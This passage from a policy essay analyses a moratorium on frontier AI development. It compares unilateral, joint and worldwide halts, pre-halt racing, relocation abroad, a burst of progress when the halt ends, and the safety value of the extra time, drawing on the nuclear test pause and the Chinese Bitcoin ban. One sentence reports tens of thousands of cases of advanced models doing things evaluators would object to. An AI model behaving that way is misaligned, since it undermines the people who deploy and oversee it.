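In the earlier merger example, a government project with only one company's computing power would take about as long to build AGI as each company would have, so the moratorium would end the domestic race without bringing AGI closer. The project could pause for up to a year before China caught up. If the government took over all three companies' chips, AGI would come a year sooner, as in a merger. China might speed up in either case, since it would be competing with a state project.

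American law could also apply more strictly to companies than to the state. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend how to oversee them. MIRI notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the oversight options include nationalisation. If companies had to stop, many of their researchers might then do the same work for the government, with less outside scrutiny.

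#### Both leading countries stop

A joint halt answers the West Point objection for a while, because neither country loses its position to the other. Those outside the halt could still catch up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their nuclear tests in late 1958, and France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In AI, countries other than the United States and China would start with few chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%. If developers elsewhere have a tenth of the total, better algorithms could make up for the tenfold difference in about 27 months if efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, or 15 months if it grows sixfold. It would probably take longer, because the laboratories that make many of these improvements would have stopped. The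 United States could also refuse to export more chips. The two governments would therefore have perhaps one to three years to persuade other countries to join.

#### Everyone stops

A worldwide halt would leave only hidden projects, which could not easily assemble tens of thousands of chips. The halt would have to cover armies and intelligence services, or it would turn into the second case. It is the safest of the four cases in principle but the hardest to arrange, because each government would have to believe that the others' secret programmes had stopped too.

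### Hurrying before, moving during and catching up after

A halt can speed up work just before it starts. In the seven weeks before the 1958 nuclear test pause, the United States set off 37 devices in Nevada. AI companies would have a similar reason to hurry if a law froze their positions on a known date, because whoever led on that date would keep the lead.

Eighteen months' notice would give companies plenty of time to train more powerful models before a limit took effect. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, "effective computing power", which combines the two, grows 15-fold a year. Over 18 months it would grow 58-fold, even if companies did not hurry. An emergency order with little notice would avoid most of this growth. Congress could also set the limit at the level companies had reached when it announced the bill, so that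 later training runs would bring no lasting advantage. Companies might still carry out those runs in the hope that the bill would fail.

#### Moving abroad or underground

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses of specialised computers to earn digital currency. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to almost nothing in July. Many miners shipped their machines abroad, and the American share roughly doubled to 35% by August. By September about a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, apparently in secret.

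AI developers would find it harder to move than cryptocurrency miners. Mining machines can work independently in small groups, but a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections and a huge supply of electricity. Governments can also restrict where their citizens work. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American staff left Chinese chip companies. A laboratory that did move could take a year or more to find a site and power, which would slow the race in the meantime.

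Individual researchers could leave more easily, and they would take their ideas with them. A country that halted alone would lose some of them to rivals. This is another reason to halt jointly, or to pay researchers to work on safety at home.

A halt cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and users could keep improving them by adding software tools or training them further on a few chips. But a ban on new frontier models would leave no newer systems to copy, so downloadable models would probably improve more slowly once they had caught up with the existing frontier. The halt would also have to cover large training runs by developers of downloadable models, many of whom are Chinese.

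#### A burst when the halt ends

The Soviet Union ended the nuclear-test pause in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Its weapons laboratories had kept working during the pause.

AI companies could prepare in the same way by buying chips and studying algorithms during a halt. The table shows how much of the delay from a one-year halt this would cancel, assuming capabilities follow effective computing power and companies use their new chips and algorithms as soon as the halt ends.

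| What continues during the halt | Jump in effective computing power | Ordinary progress gained at once | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chip growth nor algorithm research | None | None | 12 months |
| Chip growth | 2.5-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| Chip growth, and algorithm research at half speed | 6-fold | 8 months | 4 months |
| Both at full speed | 15-fold | 12 months | None |

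A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because researchers would have no intermediate systems to study. Governments could avoid it by ending the halt in stages, for example by letting developers use a little more computing power every few months. The SAFE draft's limits on the growth of capabilities could help do this. Slower chip sales would also help, and sales might slow anyway if investors expected a long halt.

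### What would the time be worth?

The main benefit of a halt is more time for safety research. Suppose the three labs in Gan's model pause development for a year before their systems become dangerous, continue their safety work, and then race at the same speed as before. If safety research reduces danger at the rate assumed in the model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 39%. A two-year pause lowers it to 16%.

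The labs might race faster afterwards because each month of delay would reduce the risk by less. Even at full speed, the risk after a one-year halt would be about 45%. So a halt could help even if the race fully resumed, though a burst of progress at the end would reduce the benefit by leaving less time for later safety research.

One objection to a halt is that researchers need more advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. If safety research were only half as productive during a one-year halt, the halt would lower the risk only to 56%, rather than to 39%. But researchers already have plenty to study in existing models. According to LawAI, Axios has reported tens of thousands of cases in which advanced models did something that independent evaluators would object to, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among those investigating.

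Companies might also spend the extra time on products rather than safety. A government could require them to give safety researchers part of the computing power that the halt frees. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, even a tenth of the power freed from capability research would be 4.6% of a company's total, nearly as much as each lab in Gan's model spends on safety.
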